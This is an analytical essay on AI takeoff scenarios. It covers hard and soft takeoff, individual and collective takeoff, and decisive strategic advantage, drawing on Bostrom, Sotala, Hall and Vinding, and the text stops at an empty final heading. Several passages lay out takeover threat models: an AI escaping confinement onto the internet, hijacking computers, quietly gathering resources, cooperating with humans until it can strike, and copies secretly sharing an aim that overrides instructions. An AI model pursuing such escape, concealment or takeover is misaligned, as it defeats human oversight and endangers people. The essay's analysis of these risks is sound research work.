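# Individual and collective AI takeoff, unipolar and multipolar outcomes, and decisive strategic advantage

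## Background: what a takeoff is and why the number of AIs matters

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that humans can do. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. A takeoff is the period in which AI advances from AGI to superintelligence. Writers on the future of AI disagree about how long a takeoff would last, whether it would involve one AI or many, and who would be in charge at the end. Much of the disagreement stems from the problem of alignment, or making an AI's goals match what the people who build and use it actually want.

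The discussion took its present form in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration and coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage big enough to take over the world. Between 2016 and 2018, Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, broke the standard takeover story into parts in a series of blog posts. His book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019) presents the parts together as alternative routes, any one of which could end in disaster.

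### Hard and soft takeoff

A takeoff is hard if it happens too fast for humans to respond, and soft if they have time to respond while it happens. This definition doesn't set a fixed number of days as the dividing line, because a month might be plenty of time for a company to act but far too little to negotiate an international treaty.

Other definitions are based on how long the takeoff lasts. *AI Takeoff*, a glossary entry on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of this literature, defines a soft takeoff as one that takes years or decades and a hard takeoff (nicknamed "foom") as one that takes minutes, days or months. Bostrom used three classes, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his book, lists as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). An eight-month takeoff is therefore hard on LessWrong's scale but moderate on Bostrom's.

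Definitions of takeoff also differ in their start and end points. Bostrom measures from roughly human-level AI to what he calls strong superintelligence. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a survey of how people use the word, quotes his standard for strong superintelligence as intelligence "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy has used a definition that starts earlier, when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020), and ends at 100 per cent. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano looks at economic output instead. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

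Suppose that AI passes the 20 per cent mark, passes the 100 per cent mark eight years later, and outstrips all of humanity combined six months after that. The takeoff lasts eight years by Open Philanthropy's definition and, if the 100 per cent mark counts as human level, about six months by Bostrom's. Two people using different definitions could therefore agree on every date and still disagree about whether the takeoff was slow.

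Tobias Baumann's proposal, described in the same survey, is the closest in spirit to the definition by human response. Baumann would track how quickly autonomous AI systems gain a larger share of the world economy, and he allows time to be measured as "political time", which is adjusted for how fast society is changing. Some critics of Bostrom's use of clock time would rather measure a takeoff against the work needed to align the systems. That seems better in principle, though nobody knows how much work alignment takes.

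What would make a takeoff fast or slow? Bostrom's answer is a simple ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If outside researchers supply a constant effort and the difficulty stays constant too, ability grows linearly. Beyond the point that Bostrom calls crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself. If the effort is then proportional to the system's ability and the difficulty stays constant, ability grows exponentially. But if the difficulty also rises in proportion to ability, the two cancel and growth is linear again. The formula therefore determines how fast a takeoff would be only when combined with assumptions about how both quantities change.

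The reading guide illustrates crossover with an example that falls far short of it. If Google made its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its staff spent perhaps 0.5 per cent of their working hours using search, the company would save about 0.05 per cent of its work time and make its next improvements 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is far too weak to notice. Bostrom expected effort to rise and recalcitrance probably to fall once AI reached human level, so he thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. The reading guide does not accept this argument.

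### Four questions that people run together

In older usage, "hard takeoff" meant more than a fast takeoff. LessWrong's entry describes an increase in capability that is both abrupt and local, and in the scenario Yudkowsky defended, a single intelligence quickly becomes too capable for the rest of the world to control. Used this way, the term combines claims about how fast capability grows, whether the growth is local, and whether the rest of the world can control the result. These claims are better considered separately.

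The distinction between hard and soft takeoff concerns only how fast AI capability grows, and therefore how much time people have to respond.

Ability might grow within one AI that improves itself, or across a large population of AIs that trade and share what they learn, even if no single one of them could match humanity. Sotala calls the first an individual takeoff and the second a collective takeoff.

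Unipolar and multipolar outcomes differ in how many actors hold power after a takeoff. An actor can be an AI, a company, a government, or people and machines acting together. The outcome is unipolar if one decision-maker holds controlling power over the world (Bostrom calls such a world order a singleton) and multipolar if several hold power and none can control the rest. A government that runs a million obedient AIs counts as one actor because it is a single decision-maker.

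Bostrom uses the term decisive strategic advantage (DSA) for technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. An actor with a DSA could dominate everyone else if it tried, but it may not end up in charge.

Two invented cases show that an answer to one question does not fix the answers to the others.

In the first, two laboratories, Elm and Birch, each finish a human-level system in the same week. Each system spends the next twenty days redesigning itself, and by the end of the month both far exceed human ability in nearly every domain. The takeoff is hard, since no parliament has had time to pass a law, and the growth takes place inside individual systems. Neither system can disable the other, and each guards its own factories and power stations, so two equal rivals hold power and neither has a DSA. If Elm instead had a ten-day head start and could, during those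 ten days only, shut Birch down and rule unopposed, it would temporarily have a DSA. If Elm's directors declined to use it and Birch caught up, the month would still end with two equal powers.

In the second case, AI improves a little every year for forty years. Thousands of firms sell systems to one another and copy one another's methods, no firm stays more than a few months ahead, and legislatures rewrite their AI laws many times. Then, after a war scare, every government signs a treaty that puts all the world's armed forces under one ruler. The takeoff was soft and growth was spread across the economy, but the outcome is unipolar. A DSA did not produce this outcome, since no state could have conquered the rest before the treaty. If one state had instead used a new cyberweapon to disarm all the others in year thirty, growth would have been just as slow, but a DSA would have produced the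 single ruler.

The literature often blurs these distinctions. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* treats Sotala's individual and collective takeoff as roughly synonymous with local and global growth in the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate, and lists "unipolar", "multipolar" and "decisive strategic advantage" as related terms. A commenter on that post objected that the growing systems actively compete in a multipolar takeoff but not in a collective one, at least in the short term. The wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* separates speed from DSA. Its table has one column for whether a project suddenly pulls ahead of everyone else in the world combined, and another for whether a project gains a DSA. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has a "no" in the first and a "yes" in the second, so at least one well-known position depends on the distinction. But the page puts DSA and unipolar outcome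 in a single column, where the treaty version of the second case above would not fit.

Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* separates more factors than most accounts do. Its summary table has separate entries for where an AI's capability comes from, whether there is one AI or several, and how large the strategic advantage is. Sotala builds scenarios by choosing from each entry. One combines an intelligence explosion with a single escaped AI. In another, many AIs gradually take over the running of society because they are profitable and good at the work. Policy writers also treat speed and concentration as distinct. The scenario study by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations includes both corporate power consolidation and rapid takeoff among its pathways.

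The four answers may still be statistically dependent. In *AI risk model*, Sotala (2016) suggests that a takeoff of only a few months makes a single AI more likely, because the first system past some critical threshold may dominate before others arrive. Successful containment would make a single AI less likely, since rival projects could catch up while the first AIs were confined. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* includes a doubt about Kokotajlo's combination, on the grounds that an actor with a DSA could probably pull far ahead in AI soon afterwards anyway. These are causal claims that need evidence, and definitions that merge the questions hide that need.

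### What turns on the answers

The main issue is whether the values of the first powerful AI will determine the future. Yudkowsky and Bostrom worried most about a hard takeoff in which a single system gains a DSA. Sotala explains in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that such an AI would be in control, with whatever values its makers happened to give it, so they would have to get those values right on the first try. Engineers ordinarily release something, watch it fail and repair it, but a flawed AI with a DSA could prevent the repair. Getting an AI to obey its owners faithfully would also raise a problem, because the owners' values would then prevail.

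A slow takeoff poses different problems from a fast one. Bostrom expected a slow takeoff to give governments and other institutions time to react, and to let people test each somewhat stronger system before building the next. But having time to respond does not guarantee that anyone will. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes a route on which employers replace workers with machines to lower costs and improve efficiency and quality, and keep doing so as the machines become more general, until AI controls large parts of society. AI could gain this control without defeating anyone. On this route, the values of any one early system matter less than the values of the many systems people depend on, and whether anyone still has the power to change them.

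The number of AIs also matters for safety. A single leading project with no close competitor has time to be careful, though a great deal depends on whether it is. When several projects are close together, Sotala argues in *AI risk model*, careful teams may not have that time. If whoever deploys the most effective AI first can dominate the rest, a team that stops to add safeguards may never get to deploy. More projects also mean more chances for an accident. If each project had an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, the chance of at least one failure among ten projects would be about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95^10). The 5 per cent figure is invented, but adding projects raises the overall risk as long as it does not make each one safer.

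Some hope, however, that several AIs with conflicting goals would check one another and that humanity could play them off against each other, so that no single set of values would decide everything. Sotala finds this far from obvious, since people might be harmed in conflicts between the AIs, and superintelligent agents seem more likely to manipulate humans than to be manipulated by them. Whether he is right depends a good deal on how evenly matched the AIs are and whether any of them can gain a DSA over the others.

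Rivalry can also affect when an AI with bad values would act. An AI with no competitor has good reason to cooperate until it is sure of winning. But Sotala points out in *Some conceptual highlights* that if two AIs could each gain a DSA by preparing for long enough, then the longer either waits, the more likely the other is to move first. Either might therefore make an early attempt at poor odds if waiting would make the odds even worse. Such an attempt could fail to achieve world domination and still kill hundreds of millions of people.

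## Individual and collective takeoff in Sotala's account

An AI has to become powerful before it can pose any of these dangers. Sotala's individual and collective takeoffs are two ways this could happen quickly.

### Three routes to an individual takeoff

In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) divide hard takeoffs into three kinds: hardware overhang, speed explosion and intelligence explosion. Sotala later listed the same three as the routes to an individual takeoff.

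A hardware overhang builds up when computers improve faster than the software for general intelligence. The world might then have plenty of machines powerful enough to run a human-level mind before anyone knows how to program such a mind. Once somebody finds the right algorithm, its owners could run it on thousands or millions of machines at once, perhaps much faster than a person thinks, and copy each later improvement to all of them. The jump comes from unused computing power, so the AI need not improve itself. But the software has to arrive in one large step. If it got better by 1 per cent at a time, AIs would take over work gradually.

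The size of the overhang depends on how much computation a brain performs, and estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. The roboticist Hans Moravec put the figure at 10^14 operations per second, and Bostrom put it at about 10^17. The fastest supercomputer in November 2012 performed about 10^16. Nobody has a reliable way to convert brain operations into computer operations, but assuming the two are equal, that machine could have run a hundred minds by Moravec's estimate and a tenth of one by Bostrom's.

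An AI might also use machines that its makers do not own. It could earn money and spend it all on a short burst of rented computing, or break into computers over the internet, as criminals already do. According to studies cited by Sotala and Yampolskiy, the largest networks of hijacked computers contain between a few thousand and 350,000 machines. A worm called Slammer infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes.

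A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion doubted that a large overhang would still exist when AGI arrived. If extra hardware is cheap and useful, developers will have bought it while their AI was still below human level. An AI that can read extremely fast will probably have read most of the internet before reaching human level. This objection fits the way developers now train large models, but one kind of overhang remains. Training a large model takes far more computation than running a single copy, so a developer that has just finished training already has enough hardware to run a great many copies.

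In a speed explosion, intelligent machines design faster machines. An AI that thinks at human pace designs a new generation of hardware, moves onto it and thinks faster, so it finishes the next design sooner. Suppose the first design takes 24 months and each generation doubles the AI's speed. The total time is then

24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 / (1 − 1/2) = 48 months

On paper, the AI gets through infinitely many generations in four years. Physical limits would stop it long before that.

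Now suppose that a factory needs three months to make each generation, however quickly the AI designs it. After n generations, the time that has passed is

48 × (1 − 1/2^n) + 3n months

The 3n term grows without end, so the four-year limit disappears.

| Generations | Speed compared with the start | Months, design only | Months, with a three-month factory step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 24 | 27 |
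| 2 | 4 times | 36 | 42 |
| 3 | 8 times | 42 | 51 |
| 5 | 32 times | 46.5 | 61.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 48 | 78 |
| 20 | about a million times | 48 | 108 |

With the factory step, each late generation takes just over three months, so the AI's speed doubles about four times a year. This is ordinary exponential growth, but it is still very fast. The AI reaches a thousand times its original speed after ten generations, which take six and a half years. If the factory needed a year for each generation, the same ten would take about 14 years. After the first few generations, the pace depends almost entirely on how long the factory takes.

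Sotala and Yampolskiy accept that a rapid speed explosion requires machines to do most of the manufacturing, and they suggest that this much automation may exist by the time AGI does. Automation would remove the wait for human workers, but an automated factory can still take three months. Sandberg (2018) similarly observes that large physical machinery responds slowly to commands and that communication has already reached its maximum speed, although computing power still seems far from any fundamental technical limit. An AI that sped itself up by rewriting its software would not need the factory, as long as it kept finding ways to make the software more efficient.

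An AI could also become very fast without designing anything. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, assumes that computers of a given price become 1,000 times faster in ten years, which amounts to doubling in speed every year. A human-level program could then read a book in one second, complete a university course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. If speed doubled every two years instead, computers would become 32 times faster over the decade, and the lifetime's work would take more than a year.

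In an intelligence explosion, the quality of AI thought improves as an AI works out how to build a smarter AI, which builds one smarter still, and humans soon fall far behind. Yudkowsky's case for expecting this starts from the observation that people have found many ways to think better but have never been able to rewrite the mental processes that do the thinking. An AI that could edit its own program would be improving the process that makes the improvements. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that an explosion requires powerful improvements to exist and to considerably raise the rate at which the AI can improve itself further.

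Some critics doubt this condition. The computer scientist Drew McDermott sees no good examples of algorithms that can be improved indefinitely. The physicist David Deutsch argues that human minds are already universal reasoners, so a computer could at best speed up the experiments needed to test theories. Deutsch's argument would rule out minds of a higher kind than ours, but a mind like ours running a thousand times faster could still be dangerous.

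Hall reviews the failures of early self-improving programs. Two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, AM and Eurisko, came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted, but both eventually stopped making progress. Many in the field concluded that unlimited self-improvement was a "bootstrap fallacy". Hall disagrees, because science as a whole has kept improving its own methods and shows no sign of reaching a limit. He argues that if engineers can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that emulates the scientific community.

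That argument challenges the scenario in which a lone AI takes off. Hall observes that individual researchers can become so set in their ways that they stop learning, and that science gets past this because someone else tries a different approach. He concludes that self-improvement can continue without limit only once AIs reach the level of research scientists and form a community. He therefore expects a slower takeoff than many writers do. One could reply that a single AI might contain such a community by running many different lines of research at once.

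The three routes can reinforce one another. Spare hardware could let an AI think fast enough to design better chips, and those chips could support a smarter successor.

### When AI research starts to feed on itself

A hardware overhang gives a single jump, but a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion both need feedback. Bostrom's ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance can show when the feedback takes over. Let I be the system's capability and R its recalcitrance. Let c be the constant effort that outsiders supply, and let aI be the effort that the system supplies, in proportion to its capability. Then

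dI/dt = (c + aI) / R

Crossover occurs when aI = c. Total effort is then 2c, so the system improves twice as fast as outsiders alone could improve it. Doubling the pace of research is a large change for a laboratory, but it is too small to count as an intelligence explosion.

Growth after crossover depends on R. If R stays constant, growth approaches an exponential with a rate of a/R. A system that has passed crossover is not necessarily in a hard takeoff, because at a rate of 7 per cent a year its capability doubles only every ten years. At 700 per cent a year, which is a hard takeoff, capability doubles about every five weeks.

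Bostrom gives several reasons to think that recalcitrance could be low near human level. A project might be missing one last insight, it could buy much more hardware, and its AI could quickly absorb what humanity has already written. The reading guide's discussion includes good replies to each. A project can make the gains from hardware and reading only once, and would probably make them early. One could predict a missing insight in any field, but such insights rarely transform a field on a large scale.

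Bostrom also expects more effort to flow into AI once it reaches human level. The guide uses renewable energy as a small test of whether extra funding speeds up a technology. Government funding rose steeply in the early 1980s, but several measures of progress continued in nearly straight lines. This is only one example, from a field very different from AI, but it is a reason to doubt that a rush of investment alone would bring a project to crossover.

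A project's takeoff also depends on where it gets its inputs. The guide compares two imaginary projects, each a tenth the size of the rest of the world and growing at the same initial pace. One supplies all its own inputs, while the other relies at first mostly on improvements from the rest of the world. The self-sufficient project takes off much sooner and more abruptly, and the other does not reach crossover until it is as large as the rest of the world. An AI company that buys its chips, electricity and software tools from other firms looks more like the second project.

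An AI must also be good at AI research in particular. As IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* points out, a system clever enough to be a general household servant might be useless in an AI laboratory. Until AIs can do research there, the speed of progress depends on human thinking. Hall expected this stage to last for some time because he thought the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. In fact, programming was among the first skilled jobs that AI systems learned to do well, and it is one of the most useful for building better AI.

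Even so, the work that still needs people can limit the speed of the whole project. Suppose AI does its share of the research almost instantly and people do the remaining share, h, at their usual speed. The project then runs 1/h times as fast as it did with people alone, a rule known in computer design as Amdahl's law. It runs twice as fast if people still do half the work, and a hundred times as fast if they do a hundredth.

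Claims about automation in AI laboratories are therefore easy to misread. If AI does half of a laboratory's research, the laboratory is working at most twice as fast, and less if the AI is slow or people have to check its results. An intelligence explosion would show up in the pace of progress, which the share of work done by AI indicates only indirectly.

The same rule allows a takeoff to be soft for years and then turn hard. Automating the first half of the research can only double its pace, which may reassure people. Going from half to 99 per cent multiplies the pace by another fifty. Sotala and Yampolskiy give this second gain as ninety-nine times, but that figure fits a comparison with research done entirely by humans. They also describe a takeoff that seems soft for ten years, until a breakthrough in hardware makes it hard. The pace depends heavily on whether the last few per cent of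 the work can be automated. That work may include the slowest parts, such as building chips and waiting for physical experiments.

### Why an AI might do better to trade

In all three individual routes, one AI or project improves itself mostly through its own work. In *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, Sotala takes seriously the philosopher Magnus Vinding's argument that this is an odd way to become powerful.

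Vinding starts from a common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. People achieve their goals with tools, a word he uses broadly. Some tools are in the brain, such as the ability to recognise faces, and some are in the body, such as vocal cords. Others are physical devices, or ideas and ways of thinking that people learn from those around them. The economy is also a tool, since almost anyone can use it to order things that no single person could make, such as a laptop or even a pencil.

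On this view, an isolated human is hardly more capable than an isolated chimpanzee. Neither can read, and a tribe of thirty humans has about as little control over the Earth as a group of thirty chimpanzees. Humans' advantage is their ability to accumulate information, especially through language, and this ability becomes impressive only when millions of people cooperate. People can also draw on more of each other's work now that their networks are global and not limited to one tribe, as a hunter-gatherer's was.

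An AI that only matched one human would therefore have very little power. To defeat humanity, it would need something like the abilities of human society, and the easiest way to get those would be to join that society and use its resources peacefully. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen makes the stronger claim that the distributed intelligence of many minds always outmatches a single mind.

Hall reaches a similar conclusion through economics. While an AI is improving its own software, the rest of the economy is improving similar software too, so the AI should concentrate on what it does best and buy everything else.

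A made-up example shows why this holds even for an AI that is better than everyone else at everything. Suppose the AI needs 10 hours to write a planning program and 6 hours to write a vision program, while other firms need 100 hours and 12 hours. A firm that wants a planning program would gain by trading up to eight vision programs for one, since it can write those eight in 96 hours. The AI would need 48 hours to write the eight vision programs itself, but it can get them by spending 10 hours on a planning program to trade.

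*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, presents Hall's point as one about scale. A lone AI that improved itself into a world power would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people, with all their natural resources and machinery. People who want power usually go into finance, politics or technology companies, and few try to take over the world on their own. An AI might have the same reasons to sell its services.

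The argument is about how an AI would best gain resources, and much less about what it would do with them. As the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay also notes, an AI that wanted to spread could become a product that many people install. It might then use those copies to seize control without an intelligence explosion. Vadim Kosoy, commenting on Sotala's post, expects an AI to cooperate with humanity only until it has prepared something better. He also questions the comparison between one mind and a whole society, because ten times as many people do not achieve ten times as much when they must spend time communicating and coordinating. One very capable AI therefore might not need to match the sum of all human minds, and it would begin with all the knowledge humanity has accumulated.

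Trade also depends on the parties respecting each other's property. In *Human-AGI Integration and Trade*, prhodes says that Hall's arrangement needs AIs with law-abiding values and humans who recognise the rights of AIs. An AI that could steal computing power without being caught would have less reason to pay for it.

### How a trading community could outgrow humanity

Hall does not think trade keeps humans safe. At first, the few AIs would buy from humans whatever they could not make. As their numbers and knowledge grew, they would trade more and more with one another, mainly because of speed.

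If an AI thinks 1,000 times as fast as a human, waiting an hour for a human to finish a job would feel to it like 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Waiting for a job that takes a human an eight-hour day would feel like eleven months. Another AI of the same speed could do the hour-long job in 3.6 seconds, which would feel to the first AI like an hour. When the first AI cannot continue until the job is finished, human labour may not be worth the wait, even if it is free.

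But not every job is urgent, and the AI can do something else during those six weeks. It might still hire humans for work that can wait, provided they cost less than the computing power needed to do the same work. In a long-run model by Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, people may keep some tasks that are not essential to growth even after computers can perform all economically valuable work. Their wages approach the value of the computing power that would replace them, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Hall probably goes too far in suggesting that AIs would trade exclusively with each other, but his broader conclusion still holds, since people could keep their jobs while their part in the economy became negligible.

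Hall suggests that the AI community might grow from 30,000 human equivalents to about 5 billion in a decade. That is an increase of about 167,000 times, and would require the community to double roughly every seven months.

Growth like this looks small for a long time. After five years the community would do the work of about 12 million people, comparable to one small country. After eight years it would do the work of about 450 million, so more than nine-tenths of the growth would come in the last two years of the decade. A government that waited until AIs formed a large part of the economy would have little of the decade left.

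Hall's rate is demanding but not absurd for an industry that attracts heavy investment, if hardware improves as fast as he assumes. In *Self-improving AI*, he assumes that computers of a given price become 1,000 times faster in ten years, which would account for about ten of the 17 doublings. The remaining 167-fold increase would have to come from buying more machines or running the same minds more efficiently. If hardware improved only 32-fold, these other sources would have to supply an increase of more than 5,000 times.

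A decade would count as a soft takeoff by many definitions. Hall worries more about how quickly the community's ideas could change. AIs that think fast and share a network could abandon one set of values for another within minutes, all over the world, and no human could supervise them in real time. Even if the community took years to grow, people might have almost no time to respond to a change in its behaviour. Sotala accepts that such a community could "collectively foom off", and says the result might look much like a traditional individual takeoff, depending on how long the growth took.

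### Tacit knowledge, factories and chimpanzees

Vinding expects AIs to depend on humans for a long time because of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have but never write down. For example, workers know how to turn the right handles on an oil rig, and most people can read a face without being able to explain how. People learn much of this only through trial and error. To expand the economy, any system must work with the people who have this knowledge.

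Sotala replies that tacit knowledge is mostly pattern recognition, which AI was already learning quickly when he wrote. Computers had begun to outperform people at recognising faces. A DeepMind AI had made power use in Google's data centres 15 per cent more efficient, although Google's engineers had already worked hard to improve it. AI needs data to learn from, but this gives companies a reason to collect more. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said his company might ask Google to install extra sensors where its system lacked information.

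His stronger point is that AIs do not need to learn the old ways of working. Amazon uses an algorithm to arrange goods in its warehouses, in an order that makes little sense to a person, and a computer tells the workers where to go. A new employee therefore does not need a veteran's memory of where things are. As firms reorganize around AI, much of their tacit knowledge becomes obsolete.

This is persuasive about warehouses, but Sotala imagines AGI arriving "after several decades" of such rebuilding. If it arrives much sooner, most hospitals, building sites and oil rigs will still depend on knowledge in people's heads, and Vinding's argument will be stronger than Sotala allows. An early AGI would have more reason to keep trading with humans than a late one.

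Manufacturing is a harder limit, because a factory takes time to make things even when its operator knows exactly what to do. Sotala concedes that thinking fast is an advantage only in mental work, and that an AI that needed something made might as well order it from humans. Another commenter on his post thought he had not considered all the consequences of this. The commenter argued that slow manufacturing and transport seem to rule out takeoffs lasting minutes or days, and might stretch a takeoff over several decades if progress depends heavily on physical experiments.

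The commenter is right about any takeoff that needs new hardware, as the factory step in the speed explosion showed. A takeoff through better software on existing machines could be faster, but the AIs would still need electricity and spare parts. A community of AIs that had surpassed humans intellectually might therefore still depend on human workers to keep its computers running.

Vinding's comparison with chimpanzees is the weakest of his premises, and evidence in Hall's own paper can be used against it. Humans and chimpanzees share almost the same genes and had a common ancestor about five million years ago. Yet humans live all over the planet, while only about 100,000 chimpanzees remain, fewer than the number of humans born in a day. Neanderthals had brains about 10 per cent larger than ours, but their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years, and they disappeared within about 6,000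 years of modern humans reaching Europe. Hall infers that modern humans have a general ability to learn that chimpanzees and Neanderthals lacked.

If he is right, humans differ greatly from chimpanzees as individuals. The descendants of thirty humans might build a civilisation, whereas thirty chimpanzees never would, however many generations they had. Vinding can answer that the humans would still need many generations and a great many people. Both points seem correct, and together they make the chimpanzee comparison less reassuring than Vinding intends. A modest difference in how well individuals learn and pass on what they know produced an enormous difference between the species. An AI with a similar advantage over humans might need a community to make use of that advantage, but it could create one by copying itself, and each copy would start with everything the original had learned.

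### The number of AIs is a separate choice

Sotala's summary table lists individual and collective takeoff as sources of capability, along with a gradual shift of power to AIs and "crucial capabilities", which are single abilities that are dangerous enough even without superintelligence. The table lists the number of AIs separately, so either type of takeoff can occur with one AI or with several.

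| | Single AI | Multiple AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Individual takeoff | One AI improves itself and has no equal | Several AIs each improve themselves, like those of Elm and Birch |
| Collective takeoff | The community acts as one AI, or merges into one | Many AIs grow together through trade, as Hall describes |

Sotala's "classic takeover" belongs in the top left. In it, an AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers and undergoes an intelligence explosion. It escapes from confinement onto the internet, gathers influence and resources in secret, and strikes only when it can remove humanity from power. Sotala builds this scenario from five separate choices in his table: a decisive strategic advantage, a high threshold for turning against humans, an intelligence explosion, an escape and a single AI.

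Refuting one of these choices refutes the classic takeover, but not the other scenarios. If Hall is right that solitary self-improvement makes poor economic sense, the left-hand side of the top row becomes less likely and the trading community becomes more likely. Even if containment works perfectly, an AI could still gain power because its owners released it for profit.

Evidence for individual takeoff also does not show that there will be only one AI. Suppose that, in the speed explosion, a rival starts six months after the leader and follows the same path. With no factory step, the leader is 256 times as fast as the rival when it finishes its tenth generation. With a three-month factory step, it is only four times as fast at the same stage, because six months covers only two generations by then. Both cases have the same type of takeoff and the same six-month gap, so whether the leader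 is effectively alone depends on how sharply growth accelerates.

A collective takeoff might also prevent an individual one. A commenter on Sotala's post suggested that a large community of AIs could police its members and stop any of them from improving itself dangerously. The community would already have made the easy discoveries, so a newcomer could not gain an early advantage from them. It would also have specialised systems fast enough to respond to an attack. This is plausible if the collective takeoff comes first, but it would protect humans only if the community had reasons to protect them.

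Although a community has many members by definition, the bottom-left combination makes sense if the AIs share so much information and work so closely towards the same goals that counting them separately is a mistake.

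## Whether many copies of an AI count as one AI

Copying an AI onto a second computer creates two running programs, but they may share every memory and work on the same plan. Sotala asked in 2016 how several AIs would differ from one AI made of many subunits if they exchanged so much information that they could all process the same data at once. He suspected that the difference is one of degree.

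In his later book chapter, Sotala suggests that AIs may lack the individuality that humans have if the communication bandwidth between running copies is high relative to the computation inside each one. Suppose two copies each reach 1,000 conclusions an hour. If they share all of them, both know the same things, and the boundary between them hardly affects what they do. If each shares only one, they will soon have different memories and plans. No particular ratio of bandwidth to computation marks the point where one AI becomes two.

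Sotala thought it made more sense to speak of separate AIs if each had developed its own network of concepts and so had to interpret what the others sent. A commenter on his post replied that many ordinary programs trivially meet this condition. The commenter's class had built a music search engine that combined the results of several separate processing steps into one score, and few people would call that several AIs. The commenter thought it mattered more whether AIs had competing goals.

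### Four tests

"One AI" can mean at least four things, and much of the confusion comes from mixing them.

Copies of an AI start with the same weights, which are the numbers that a neural network learns in training and that determine how it responds to an input. The copies can still behave very differently once they receive different instructions.

The copies might have the same goals, meaning that they would rank possible outcomes in the same order. Identical instructions do not guarantee this. If two copies play chess against each other and each has the instruction "win", their goals are opposed.

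Two copies of an AI might share information, so that each can soon use what the other learns. Or they might be under common control, meaning that a single decision-maker can direct both and stop either one if it disobeys. The decision-maker could be a person, a company, another AI, or a procedure that neither copy can escape.

| | A million copies in one company | Copies serving rival customers | Different models bound by a deal |
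|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same goals | Only if the copies all care about the company's aims | No, unless training gave them an aim that overrides instructions | No, but they act on a compromise |
| Shared information | As much as the company allows | Little or none | As much as the deal requires |
| Common control | Yes, while the company can stop them | Divided between customers and developer | Yes, on matters the deal covers |

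The million copies come closest to being one AI, but the company could still make them compete. If it rewarded each copy only for finishing its own task, a copy might hide a useful discovery or take computing time that another copy needed.

Rival customers may use the same model, such as two law firms on opposite sides of a lawsuit. Each copy works for its own firm and keeps that firm's secrets. The developer can alter or withdraw both copies together if they run on its servers, but not if the firms have downloaded the weights. If training had given the model an aim of its own that it put ahead of its instructions, both copies would have that aim, and the two firms would be relying on advisers that were secretly on the same side.

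Different AIs can also act as one if they make a binding deal. Suppose one model's goal is to maximise a country's farm output and another's is to preserve its forests. They agree on a plan for every piece of land and hand enforcement to a system that neither can override. They now behave like one AI on land use, although their weights and goals still differ. The arrangement lasts only as long as neither can break it, so each would have reason to check that the other had not hidden a copy of itself to resume the conflict later. This might be very hard to verify.

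### What a group of copies can gain

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines a collective superintelligence as a group of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general fields, vastly exceeds that of any mind or organisation that exists today. No member has to be cleverer than a person. Because the definition concerns only performance, a group can satisfy it whether one counts the group as a single AI or as a million.

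*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) lists four cooperative advantages that might let software minds form such a group more easily than people do: copying, perfect cooperation, better communication and the transfer of skills.

Copying a digital mind is cheap because a copy needs only hardware. By comparison, raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, and a person usually needs two or three decades before doing productive work. Sotala cites Robin Hanson's argument that owners would keep making copies until the wage a copy could earn fell to the cost of running it. Each copy would then be poor, but the copies together would control a great deal of wealth if they could cooperate.

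Large human groups find it difficult to cooperate, for a reason Mancur Olson described in 1965. When a benefit goes to everyone and each person's contribution makes almost no difference, each does better by letting the others do the work. Sotala suggests that designers could build minds without self-interest, especially if many copies existed and the loss of one hardly threatened their shared purpose. Uploads, which are human minds running as software, might also act without self-interest if each accepted deletion as long as other copies survived. But he allows that uploads might cooperate no better than people do now.

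People often misunderstand each other because they attach different concepts to the same words. Copies would start with nearly the same concepts, and they could send each other far more information at once than people can. If skills come in separable modules, one mind could master a skill and pass it to all the others. According to Sotala, most of these advantages depend on how easily minds can be understood and modified. Copying a whole neural network is trivial, but moving one learned skill into a different network is much harder, so today's AIs have some of the advantages he describes in full and others only in part.

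Amdahl's law also applies to copies of an AI. Extra copies cannot speed up steps that must happen one after another, but they may help a group take on a bigger problem or examine the same one in more detail.

Sotala also considers an objection from Bach (2010), who argued that companies, governments and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual. On that view, AGI would make organisations stronger without making them different in kind. Sotala replies that human organisations cannot copy their members or merge their thoughts, that they become less efficient as they grow, and that small interest groups within them often take control of their goals. This reply works only if groups of AI copies avoid those failings.

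### Whether copies cooperate in experiments

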